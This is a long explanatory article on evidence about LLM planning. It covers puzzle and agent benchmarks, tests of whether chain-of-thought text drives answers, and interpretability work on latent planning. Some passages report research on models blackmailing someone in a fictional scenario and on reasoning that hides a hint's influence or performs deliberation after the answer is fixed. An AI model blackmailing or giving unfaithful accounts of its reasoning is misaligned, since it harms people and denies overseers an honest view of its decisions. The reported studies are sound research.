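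A replication supported each side on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They struggled with as few as four disks and often moved back and forth without making progress.

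On solvable river crossings, however, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Gemini therefore did not repeat the 11-move failure, Apple's most striking example, but it did repeat the Hanoi failure, even with short answers.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the AI critic Gary Marcus largely sided with Apple but conceded that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks. He argued that we invented computers to solve large, tedious problems reliably. That is a fair demand to make of a product, but people who can reason still make mistakes with eight disks, so failing there can't by itself prove that a system doesn't reason.

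### Do newer models still collapse?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were wrong. He blamed a quirk in how developers had trained older models and said the problem is gone from GPT-5.5 onwards, but gave no figures. He added that it would be interesting to run the tests again. Kambhampati, who thinks the Apple study exposed a limit on how many steps a model's training lets it follow, agrees that newer models seem able to follow more steps, though the improvement is uneven.

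A tester could easily check Bubeck's claim by giving GPT-5.5 or a later model Hanoi puzzles with 7 to 12 disks, forbidding tools, and recording the first wrong move and the length of the chain of thought. If the claim is right, accuracy should decline slowly, if at all, and the chain of thought should not shrink as the puzzles grow.

The indirect evidence is mixed. GPT-5, which is older than GPT-5.5, added more than 2,100 numbers in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues and wrote a valid elevator plan with 1,729 steps. Current models can therefore produce some very long sequences correctly. Models have also become more reliable at simple deductions. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested them on chains such as "A goes with B, B goes with C". On the largest problems, DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning was wrong more than 90% of the time. The May 2025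 version of DeepSeek-R1 was wrong less than 1% of the time, although it made more errors as the chains got longer.

Results are much worse when the steps depend on one another in more complicated ways. *LongCoT* consists of 2,500 problems in subjects such as chemistry, chess and logic. Leading models can handle each step separately, but a whole solution may take hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Both models predate GPT-5.5, so these scores don't contradict Bubeck, but they show that long reasoning was still a serious weakness shortly before the models he had in mind came out.

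### A corridor and a sliding puzzle

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removed almost all the difficulty from the box-pushing game Sokoban by reducing it to a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and one box in between. The solution is to repeat a single move the right number of times. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, and the models had to write out every move without tools.

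Accuracy declined steadily once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. The results cover DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B and GPT-5-mini (the methods section says GPT-5), with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Monti and colleagues found that the chains of thought kept getting longer, whereas Apple's team had found a drop in effort. In the long corridors, the models often repeated the same step until they ran out of tokens.

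The models' main problem was counting the squares, so this result doesn't show a 25-move limit on planning. GPT-5-mini's accuracy improved only modestly when it could describe the corridor in PDDL and pass it to a classical planner. The planner nearly always returned a solution, but often to a corridor of the wrong length. In the preprint, Monti and colleagues attributed the failures to a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". In the journal version, they replaced that phrase with one about errors that accumulate as the model writes, which fits their evidence better.

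The 8-puzzle, by contrast, is short but requires real choices. The player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid with one gap until they are in order. No starting position needs more than 31 moves. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 of these puzzles to solve without tools.

GPT-5-Thinking did best, but it solved only 8% of the puzzles from the rules alone and 30% when the prompt also demonstrated a search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle from the rules alone and none with the other prompts. Success did not fall steadily as the shortest solution got longer, so length was not the main obstacle.

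Feedback after a failure helped. The model could continue from its last legal position up to three times. Given the search prompt and hints about its mistake and the number of moves still needed, GPT-5-Thinking eventually solved 68%. Each success took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens.

In the last experiment, the models chose one move at a time from a list of legal ones, and none of them solved a single puzzle. Every GPT-5-Thinking attempt ended because the model returned to an earlier position. The test was harsh because each request showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so a model could not know which other positions it had already visited. Still, a model that worked out a complete solution from each board and played its first move would rarely go in circles, so GPT-5-Thinking was probably not doing that.

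An agent that books trips also acts one step at a time. If its scaffold doesn't record what the agent has tried, the agent could keep checking the same full hotel.

### Budgets, times and preferences

A practical plan has to meet several requirements at once, and the way a test combines them can greatly change the score. Suppose an assistant plans four trips. One goes over budget, one has an impossible connection, one ignores a request for vegetarian restaurants, and one is fine. Each requirement scored separately gets 75%, but only one of the four plans is usable. If one plan had all three faults and the others had none, the separate scores would still be 75%, but three plans would be usable.

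Benchmarks for travel and shopping, such as TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning, therefore score plans on each requirement separately and on whether they meet all the requirements together. The separate scores show what goes wrong, and the joint score shows how many plans a customer could use. Joint scores fall quickly as requirements are added, for the same reason that long tasks fail.

An assistant can make a reasonable choice for each item on a shopping list and still spend more than it needs to. Suppose a shop takes $15 off orders of $100 or more, and the cheapest versions of everything on the list total $96. Choosing a brand of coffee that costs $4 more would qualify the order for the discount and reduce the bill to $85. An assistant that always picks the cheapest version would miss this.

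A joint score should count only firm requirements, such as a couple's $600 limit. Within that limit, they might gladly pay $20 more for a quieter hotel, so a tester should score preferences like this on a scale rather than fail the whole plan over one of them.

Real requests also come with odd conditions that standard problems lack. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) adds a one-sentence condition to familiar planning problems. In one problem, a red block sits on a blue one, and reversing them takes four actions. Under the added condition, anyone who moves the red block must move a yellow block immediately afterwards, so the plan takes six actions.

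Such sentences roughly halved the success rate of four reasoning models. Success fell just as much when the models translated the problem into a formal language for a planning program. Two extra actions are too few for plan length to explain the drop. Some conditions made the problem impossible to solve, and models often fail to notice this. Others required the models to depart from a well-known solution. A trip-planning assistant could have the same trouble with "if we visit the aquarium, we have to go to the zoo the next day because we promised the kids".

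The way a user states the requirements also matters. *Can LLMs Truly Plan?* (Jung, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 204 travel-planning scenarios in several languages and formats. Reasoning models did better than others, and the choice of language made little difference. Most models planned more accurately when the requirements were in a mathematically structured form. A product could convert requirements to this form before planning, and a tester could measure how much that helps.

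Agents also have to keep following constraints throughout a task. An assistant that remembers a $600 budget on the first booking may lose track of it by the tenth. *AgentFloor* (2026) includes tasks in which the agent must stay within a step limit and follow other rules over 8 to 12 tool calls. GPT-5 passed 10% of them. If its errors were independent, it would have succeeded on about 79% of calls in a ten-call task. The best small open model passed 16%, too close to GPT-5's score to rank the two.

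### When the system has to discover the rules

All of these tests state the rules in advance. In many real tasks, people learn the rules along the way, for example when they discover that a booking site releases its cheap seats at midnight. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, tests whether AI systems can do the same in unfamiliar, game-like environments. The agent has to try things, work out how the environment responds and what the goal is, and then plan with what it has learned. At least two people without special training have solved each environment.

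When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models from that spring failed. Opus 4.7 tended to settle confidently on a wrong theory. GPT-5.5 generated more ideas, so it was more likely to find the right one, but it often failed to act on it. In one environment, it identified the important mirror effect but kept guessing that the game was something like Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

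The scores rose quickly. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Mowshowitz reports for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

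The gap of almost 30 points comes from the setup, and a company that uses Astra in a different scaffold shouldn't expect the perfect score. But the standard setup can't explain a rise from under 1% to 70% or more in eight months. Developers may have trained their models on similar games in that time, so some of the gain could come from practice with the format. Even so, the general claim that language models can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment and plan with them no longer holds.

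Longer investigations remain difficult. *Openhagen Worlds* (November 2026) has agents make discoveries through a series of linked stages. On a version of the counterfeit-coin puzzle, GPT-6.1 Sol completed two of eight investigations with 12 or 13 stages and one of eight with 16 to 20. A reference program completed all of them. These results come from trial versions, not the final test, and eight attempts in each group is a very small sample.

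From the run records, the failures on long investigations appear to be memory problems. All 32 failed runs used up their budget. In 29 of them, the agent never wrote in the notebook provided for saving its findings. In the other three, it did so only after the readings it needed had dropped out of the text it could see. Better note-taking, by the model or its scaffold, might have prevented some of these failures.

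### How long a task can agents complete?

Steps are a poor unit for comparing different kinds of work, since one step may be a click and another a day of research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's 2025 study of software tasks, which Sinha and colleagues cite, the horizon of leading models was doubling every seven months.

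The formula for accumulated errors suggests how such growth could continue while scores on short tests barely move. It also shows why a 50% horizon overstates a model's usefulness to a customer. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, the tasks a model completes 90% of the time are only about 15% as long as those it completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon would then reach 90% reliability only on tasks of up to about 18 minutes. A horizon measured on software tasks also doesn't apply to booking trips.

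Agents that operate ordinary computer programs have had much more trouble. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests long workflows across several applications. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take less than 45 minutes. On tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, no model finished more than 10%.

Scores are higher with partial credit, as they are for travel plans. Both models earned about 49% of the available credit, though GPT-5.5 used only a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.7. Half a workflow may be useful if someone can finish it, but an incomplete set of bookings may be worse than none.

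More recent models show the same pattern on programming and other command-line tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gave agents up to three hours for each of 77 tasks. Models often made considerable progress but left most tasks unsolved. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the second tier, solved 15.

GPT-6 Astra worked more efficiently than the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's solved reconstruction tasks took a median of 37 steps, compared with 67 for Sol's. Early in long runs, 28% of Astra's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with half of Sol's. Looping ended every one of GPT-5-Thinking's move-by-move attempts at the 8-puzzle, and it evidently still wasted agents' time in late 2026, though less of it.

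Models manage much shorter tasks when they have to answer without writing any reasoning first. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from June 2026, measured time horizons under this condition and found that GPT-5.5 was 50% reliable on questions that take people about three minutes. This horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's software tasks, so the two horizons aren't directly comparable, but three minutes is enough for a fair amount of planning that never appears in the chain of thought.

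## Checking whether the written reasoning drives the result

If a model can solve some problems without writing any reasoning, the text that a reasoning model writes before an answer may not have produced the answer. This matters because the visible steps are usually the evidence for the claim that a product "reasons step by step".

Suppose the trip assistant writes a chain of thought in which it starts with a $160 train fare, calculates a total over the $600 limit, and switches to a cheaper hotel. A tester can ask whether writing more such text leads to better trips, whether the comparison with $600 caused the switch, and whether the text accurately describes how the model chose the hotel. The answers can differ because extra text might help only by giving the network more computing time, or the comparison might cause the switch while the text omits the model's bias towards a certain hotel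 chain.

Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that reasoning text improves results, that much of it can be removed, and that it isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model. The experiments behind these claims are harder to reconcile, partly because they alter the text in different ways.

### Four ways to test the text

| Test | Example | Sign that the text matters | Complication |
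|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a step | Remove the line that adds up the costs | The plan goes over budget | A later line may repeat the total |
| Replace the text | Substitute dots, or reasoning about another trip | The plan gets worse | The dots still give the network extra computation |
| Insert an error | Change the fare from $160 to $260 | The plan changes to suit the new fare | The model may notice the error and correct it |
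| Vary the budget | Allow no reasoning, then 500 tokens, then 2,000 | Plans improve with more tokens | The improvement may not depend on what the text says |

The first three tests require the full chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from an edited version. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought, so most of this research uses open models.

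### Does more text improve the answers?

Written reasoning often does drive the result. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models a puzzle about an object with 60 named orientations. The prompt lists some rotations and where each one leads from every orientation, and the model has to name the final orientation. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of puzzles with four rotations when it could finish its reasoning. Without reasoning it solved at most 3%, compared with 1.7% expected from guessing. When the length of its reasoning was limited, the reasoning began to help only at 512 tokens.

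Longer written reasoning doesn't improve performance on every task. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning multiplied the number of tokens but didn't change the median length of sequence that models could count. Because the items in these sequences were identical, a model could write "37" but had no way to say which item was the 37th. The same difficulty may explain why models lost count of the squares in long Sokoban corridors.

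The length of the written reasoning is also a poor measure of how hard a problem is. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues describe a small model they trained on complicated mazes. When they gave it a grid with no walls, where the path is obvious, it often wrote extremely long traces and still failed.

Extra tokens can help even when they have no content. In 2023, researchers replaced the chains of thought of commercial models with dots and found that the dots gave no benefit. In 2024, a group including New York University researchers showed that small models could learn to use such filler, but only with special training on problems whose parts can be worked out in parallel.

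Some larger models now benefit from filler text without that training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler (dots, counting or the alphabet) between the question and the answer. One task was to solve linked equations (for example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?). Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on this task from 31% to 61%. When the task was to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, filler raised the score only from 21% to 24%.

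A tester who finds that a larger reasoning budget improves the plans should therefore compare the reasoning with an equal amount of filler. When He and colleagues did this with four open models on mathematics problems, the content of the text clearly mattered. Replacing a finished chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on the harder 2024 AIME competition.

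Shuffling the sentences in the written reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the text did. He and colleagues explain that the model only has to find the sentence that states the answer. The experiment shows that the models could not have answered without writing something useful, but it doesn't show which of the earlier sentences they needed.

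### Which steps matter?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, 2025) tried to measure the effect of each reasoning step. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much its confidence in its original final answer changed. They did this twice, first with the preceding steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed too. The second test can detect a step that is informative but repeats something the model has already written.

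Suppose confidence falls from 95% to 93% when the preceding steps are intact, and from 40% to 20% when they are altered. The step's score is 0.11, the average of the two changes (0.02 and 0.20). Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less.

In an updated version of the study with newer models, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on the MATH benchmark were decorative by this standard. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Steps in which a model appears to check its own work could also be decorative. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps, the model kept most of its accuracy, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy.

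These percentages probably overstate how much of the text is useless. An essential early step may barely change the model's confidence because the model is still too far from the answer. Deleting a step from a finished chain also leaves its result in the later steps. If the trip assistant subtracts the fare from the budget and later writes "$440 is left, so the hotel can cost $140 a night", deleting the subtraction doesn't remove the $440, but the assistant might never have written the later line without doing the subtraction first.

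Zhao and colleagues partly answered this objection by training Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened chains. Its reasoning on new MATH problems then fell from an average of 732 tokens to 488, while accuracy stayed at 88%. They describe this as a 66% reduction, but 488 is only a third less than 732. At least a third of the text was unnecessary for this model on these problems.

Errors inserted into a model's reasoning have less effect when the model can keep writing. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all nine had solved. The edits included wrong steps, invented mathematical facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models usually recovered and gave the right answer, especially the larger ones.

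Recovery made the reasoning chains longer, by more than 200% in some settings. The models often wrote "wait" or "let me check" and then worked around the error. Paraphrasing the reasoning, which should be harmless, removed many of these expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy. So if a tester changes the fare and the trip assistant returns the same plan, the tester needs to read the reasoning that follows the change. An assistant that writes "wait, the fare was $160" has used the changed text, even though its plan is the same.

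An edit can also fail because it doesn't fit the model's own reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail entirely. Models also tended to restate ideas that the researchers had deleted. They therefore recommend generating many continuations from the same point and comparing those that contain an idea with those that never return to it.

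### Training on wrong or irrelevant reasoning

Kambhampati's group changed the models' training text. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps that the search method A* took to solve it, and the resulting path. In some versions of the training text, the steps came from solving a different maze.

Models trained on these swapped records found correct paths about as often as models trained on the right ones, and sometimes more often. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed the two. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that every trace written by models trained on swapped records was invalid for the maze they were solving. The group also found that, in question answering, Llama and Qwen models trained on wrong intermediate steps and correct answers did better than those trained on correct steps.

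A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning before it was correct. But the maze experiment is weaker evidence about the written reasoning of ordinary reasoning models, because a model trained on irrelevant records learns not to depend on their meaning. The mazes were also presumably small enough to solve without a useful written search. Models with ordinary reasoning training did far worse on competition mathematics when He and colleagues replaced their written reasoning with filler.

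Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate text improves performance, but they object to calling it "thinking" and to treating it as an explanation users can rely on. They suggest that the text works like an addition to the prompt, making a correct answer more likely whether or not it makes sense to a person. This fits Kambhampati's view that models perform approximate retrieval.

The group has also criticized ReAct, a way of prompting agents with examples that alternate written thoughts and actions. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) varied these prompts on household tasks in a text game and purchases in a simulated online shop. The written thoughts and their content had little influence on success, which depended most on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task.

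The critique is about a prompting method, and models trained to reason may use their text differently. Still, if a vendor demonstrates an agent that writes "I should compare prices first," that doesn't show that the sentence affects what the agent buys. The agent may also succeed only because the prompt contains a very similar purchase.

### Looking ahead in a board game

In the most detailed study of planning in written reasoning, *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. Every pair of models played four games, for a total of 1,404.

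The full reasoning was available for only 14 models, which wrote 9,696 traces. GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. The first level contains the moves the player considered, the next contains the opponent's possible replies, and so on. In a check of 140 traces, GPT-5 found the same maximum depth as a human annotator 98.6% of the time and exactly the same tree 75% of the time.

The models looked 1.78 moves ahead on average, counting each player's turn as one move, while an earlier study estimated that people look four to six ahead. That study inferred the human depth by fitting a mathematical model to people's moves, whereas Chen and colleagues counted the moves the language models wrote down. People might write down fewer moves than they consider, and a language model might compute some replies without writing them down, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

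Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from the tree in two ways. The full-tree model scored the positions at the ends of the branches and worked backwards, assuming that each player would choose the best option. The myopic model scored only the position right after each candidate move. The myopic model better fitted the choices of all 13 language models that had enough data. When the two methods predicted different moves and one of them was right, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times.

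Fitting a formula can't show that the deeper text had no effect, so the researchers also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and made the models choose again immediately. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| Text removed or restored | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision removed | 0–2.1% |
| Final decision and all discussion of the chosen move removed | 32–60.2% |
| Final decision and the longest discussion of a rejected move removed | 0–1.2% |
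| Discussion of the chosen move removed, then paragraphs restored if they mention only the player's first move | 2.5–4.5% |
| Paragraphs about the opponent's replies restored as well | 2.1–3.7% |

The discussion of the chosen move clearly influenced the choice, although the models often picked the same move without it. Restoring the shallow paragraphs brought back nearly all of the original choices, and adding the opponent's replies made almost no further difference.

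This is weaker evidence against deep planning than it appears. A paragraph that says only "this move looks strongest" counts as shallow, even if the model reached that verdict by considering several replies. The deletion test can't detect this, because deleting the analysis leaves the verdict in place. The prediction test avoids this problem, but its scoring formula gives credit for three in a row, so the score reflects an opponent's threat to win without any lookahead to the next move.

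Chen and colleagues addressed part of that concern by repeating the analysis with a more general scoring formula. The myopic model still beat the full-tree model for every language model. However, in a version that allowed partial weight on deeper positions, that weight was now above zero in three cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at its medium reasoning setting, 0.21 at its high setting, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking.

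Models that considered more moves won more often, and GPT-OSS-120B searched more and won more at the high setting than at the medium one. The gain came mainly from considering more candidate moves. Search depth did not predict the win rate after controlling for the number of candidate moves.

The study covers one game, and the researchers couldn't examine the traces of closed models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which returned only summaries. Ignoring distant positions may be sensible for a model that makes mistakes when it predicts them. The results show that a trace can contain more lookahead than the decision uses, but models may still be able to plan far ahead on other problems, since some have written valid plans with hundreds of steps.

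### Problems that require written steps

A theoretical argument supports the view that written reasoning helps produce the result. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process each token through a fixed stack of layers. The output of the last layers can return to the first only as a token that the model writes. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) conclude in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that any sufficiently long sequence of steps, each depending on the one before, must pass through the text.

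Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate how many basic operations, such as additions and multiplications, Google's Gemma 3 models can carry out in a row before writing a token. The smallest model can carry out at most 4,490 and the largest at most 11,662, though the true limits may be lower. They also point out that, under widely believed conjectures, planning when actions have uncertain results is among the problems that need long sequences of steps.

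He and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers on an abstract version of the rotation puzzle. Those that wrote down the orientation after every rotation perfectly solved puzzles with up to 128 rotations. When the researchers erased that text, accuracy fell to chance. Transformers trained to answer without it could track only about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

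These results show that written steps can be necessary, but not that a particular product's tasks require them. Large models have many more layers, and planning a weekend in Chicago may need fewer dependent steps than they can manage internally. Qwen3-32B's failure on four rotations without text can't be due to the theoretical limit, because a two-layer network handled twice as many. Qwen3-32B had probably never learned to do the task without writing out the steps.

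The limit also depends on the network's design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related measure and finds that it has grown slowly in open models, mostly in line with the number of layers. A network that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, as GPT-6 Astra does according to a press report, could do more computation before writing anything.

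Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture through its chain of thought, without a program to check the proof, and that "the model is reasoning like a human would". A long proof has many steps that depend on earlier ones, so the written reasoning very probably contributed to the result. It is harder to judge whether the process resembled human reasoning. Bubeck said that anyone could look at the chain of thought, but OpenAI had published only an edited version.

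### Is the text a truthful account?

A model's written reasoning can be necessary for its answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. *Reasoning Theater*, by Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), compares what DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B wrote with their internal activity. On easy general-knowledge questions, the researchers could identify the final answer from that activity long before it appeared in the text, while the models kept writing as if they were still working it out. On difficult science questions, the researchers found more signs of genuine reasoning.

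Boppana and colleagues also found that phrases such as "aha", and moments when a model changed course, occurred almost only in responses where its internal prediction of the answer shifted a lot. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that "aha" can't signal a sudden internal change, because the model has no internal state of that kind. Boppana and colleagues' finding is evidence that such phrases aren't pure imitation, though it doesn't show that writing "aha" causes the shift.

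The written reasoning sometimes follows the model's computation closely. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its solutions to linked equations, Brauer and colleagues detected each intermediate value inside the network just before the model wrote it.

Written reasoning can also be accurate but leave out an important influence. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied increasingly long portions of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, and the model also wrote "wait" 30% less often when it had received a hint. A trip assistant could similarly write a sensible comparison of hotels that gradually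 favours a sponsored one.

Users may not notice when the written reasoning doesn't drive the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment in which people saw answers they couldn't check. Showing people the reasoning, or a summary of it, increased their trust in both right and wrong answers, so they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

A company that buys a product with a hidden chain of thought can't change the $160 fare in the middle of the reasoning. It can still change the fare that the search tool returns, run the assistant at several reasoning settings, and check whether each plan fits the budget.

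## Looking for planning inside the model

A model might also plan inside the network without writing the plan in its chain of thought. For example, the trip assistant could choose a hotel before it writes anything about hotels. Researchers call this latent planning and look for it in the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

### Why predicting a later word is not enough

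Suppose a model always writes the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads information from the model's internal activity, to predict what the model will write three numbers later. When the model has just written 4, the probe would predict 10. But the model only has to add 2 each time, so it doesn't need to represent 10 in advance. The probe can succeed by learning that 10 always comes three numbers after 4.

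Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this example because earlier studies had treated successful prediction as evidence of planning. They also repeated one of those studies, giving models the first sentence of a short story and asking for a second sentence that introduced an animal. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the model's activity at the end of the prompt.

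Hanna and Ameisen then replaced that activity with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the activity had contained the plan, the model should have switched to the other animal. It did so less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. The probe had probably picked up clues that the model could still find elsewhere in the prompt.

Longer texts raise the same problem. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. They trained probes to predict whether a coming event would change a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. The probes beat the base rates for at least the next four events, but their advantage over programs that saw only the text was reliable only for the next event. Someone who has read about a quarrel can expect a relationship to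 change soon without knowing what the author has planned.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen therefore ask for evidence from interventions, in which researchers alter the internal activity and see how the text changes. By their definition, a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or idea that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word or idea later, beyond the very next token.
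- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

Their example of the difference is "The capital of Texas is Austin." A model may already have a representation of Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing it might stop the model from writing "Austin". That would meet the first condition. But the model would write "is" whichever city came next, so the representation did not influence the word leading up to "Austin".

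The second condition makes this a small version of planning in the ordinary sense. The later word is the goal, and the words before it are the actions that lead to it.

### The rabbit in the second line

The best-known evidence comes from a couplet completed by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, and it added, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

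The model could have improvised, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected this and set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

To look inside the model, the researchers trained a second network that approximates it using units called features. A feature often responds to a single concept, such as a word or a rhyme, so it is easier to interpret than one of the model's own neurons. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

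The researchers then altered the activity at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. Adding the "green" feature at other points in the text did not have this effect.

The words before the rhyme changed too. The "rabbit" features had helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. Without them, the model chose a construction that suited "habit". Another poem makes the change easier to see. Its first line was "The silver moon casts its gentle light":

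| Change at the line break | Second line |
|---|---|
| None | Illuminating the peaceful night |
| "Green" added | Upon the meadow's verdant green |
| "Rabbit" added | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit |

The meadow prepares for "green", and the path gives the rabbit somewhere to be. These examples meet both conditions.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. This measures how well it can write towards a word researchers supply, not how often it chooses one in advance on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model didn't always plan. They also warn that they chose to present successes and that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

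### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic has not released its weights. Hanna and Ameisen instead used a much simpler task and five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

One prompt reads "Someone who handles financial records is", and the expected continuation is "an accountant". The model has to write the article before the noun that determines it. If it writes "an" because "accountant" will follow, it has prepared for a later word.

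Of the 458 prompts, 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers scored the two articles separately. Every model chose "a" correctly in more than 80% of cases. The results for "an" were very different:

| Model size (parameters) | Chose "an" when it was right | Planning features on these prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Seldom active |
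| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, more often at 8 billion | Far fewer active in failures than in successes |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Many active in both |

The smaller models often produced the intended noun when the researchers supplied the right article, so not knowing the noun doesn't fully explain their failures. In a similar task, some animals left and the model had to finish a sentence beginning "Now there". Small models got the number of remaining dogs right but the verb wrong, writing "there are 1 dog".

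Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, networks that approximate part of each layer with 163,840 features, most of them inactive at any moment. They traced which features influenced the choice of article. For the accountant prompt, features for accounting activated others that promote a word beginning with "acc", which in turn activated features that promote "an".

They used an automatic rule to check the whole set. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the end of the prompt and passed one of two tests. The first test was whether the feature directly promoted the planned noun or its beginning. The second was whether the noun appeared in five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly.

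When the researchers set a model's planning features to zero on prompts it had answered correctly, the probability of "an" fell where that was the right article. When they multiplied the features by five on prompts it had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change to the planning features had much effect on "a", which is far more common in English. A model can write "a" by default, and needs to anticipate the noun mainly when the right article is "an".

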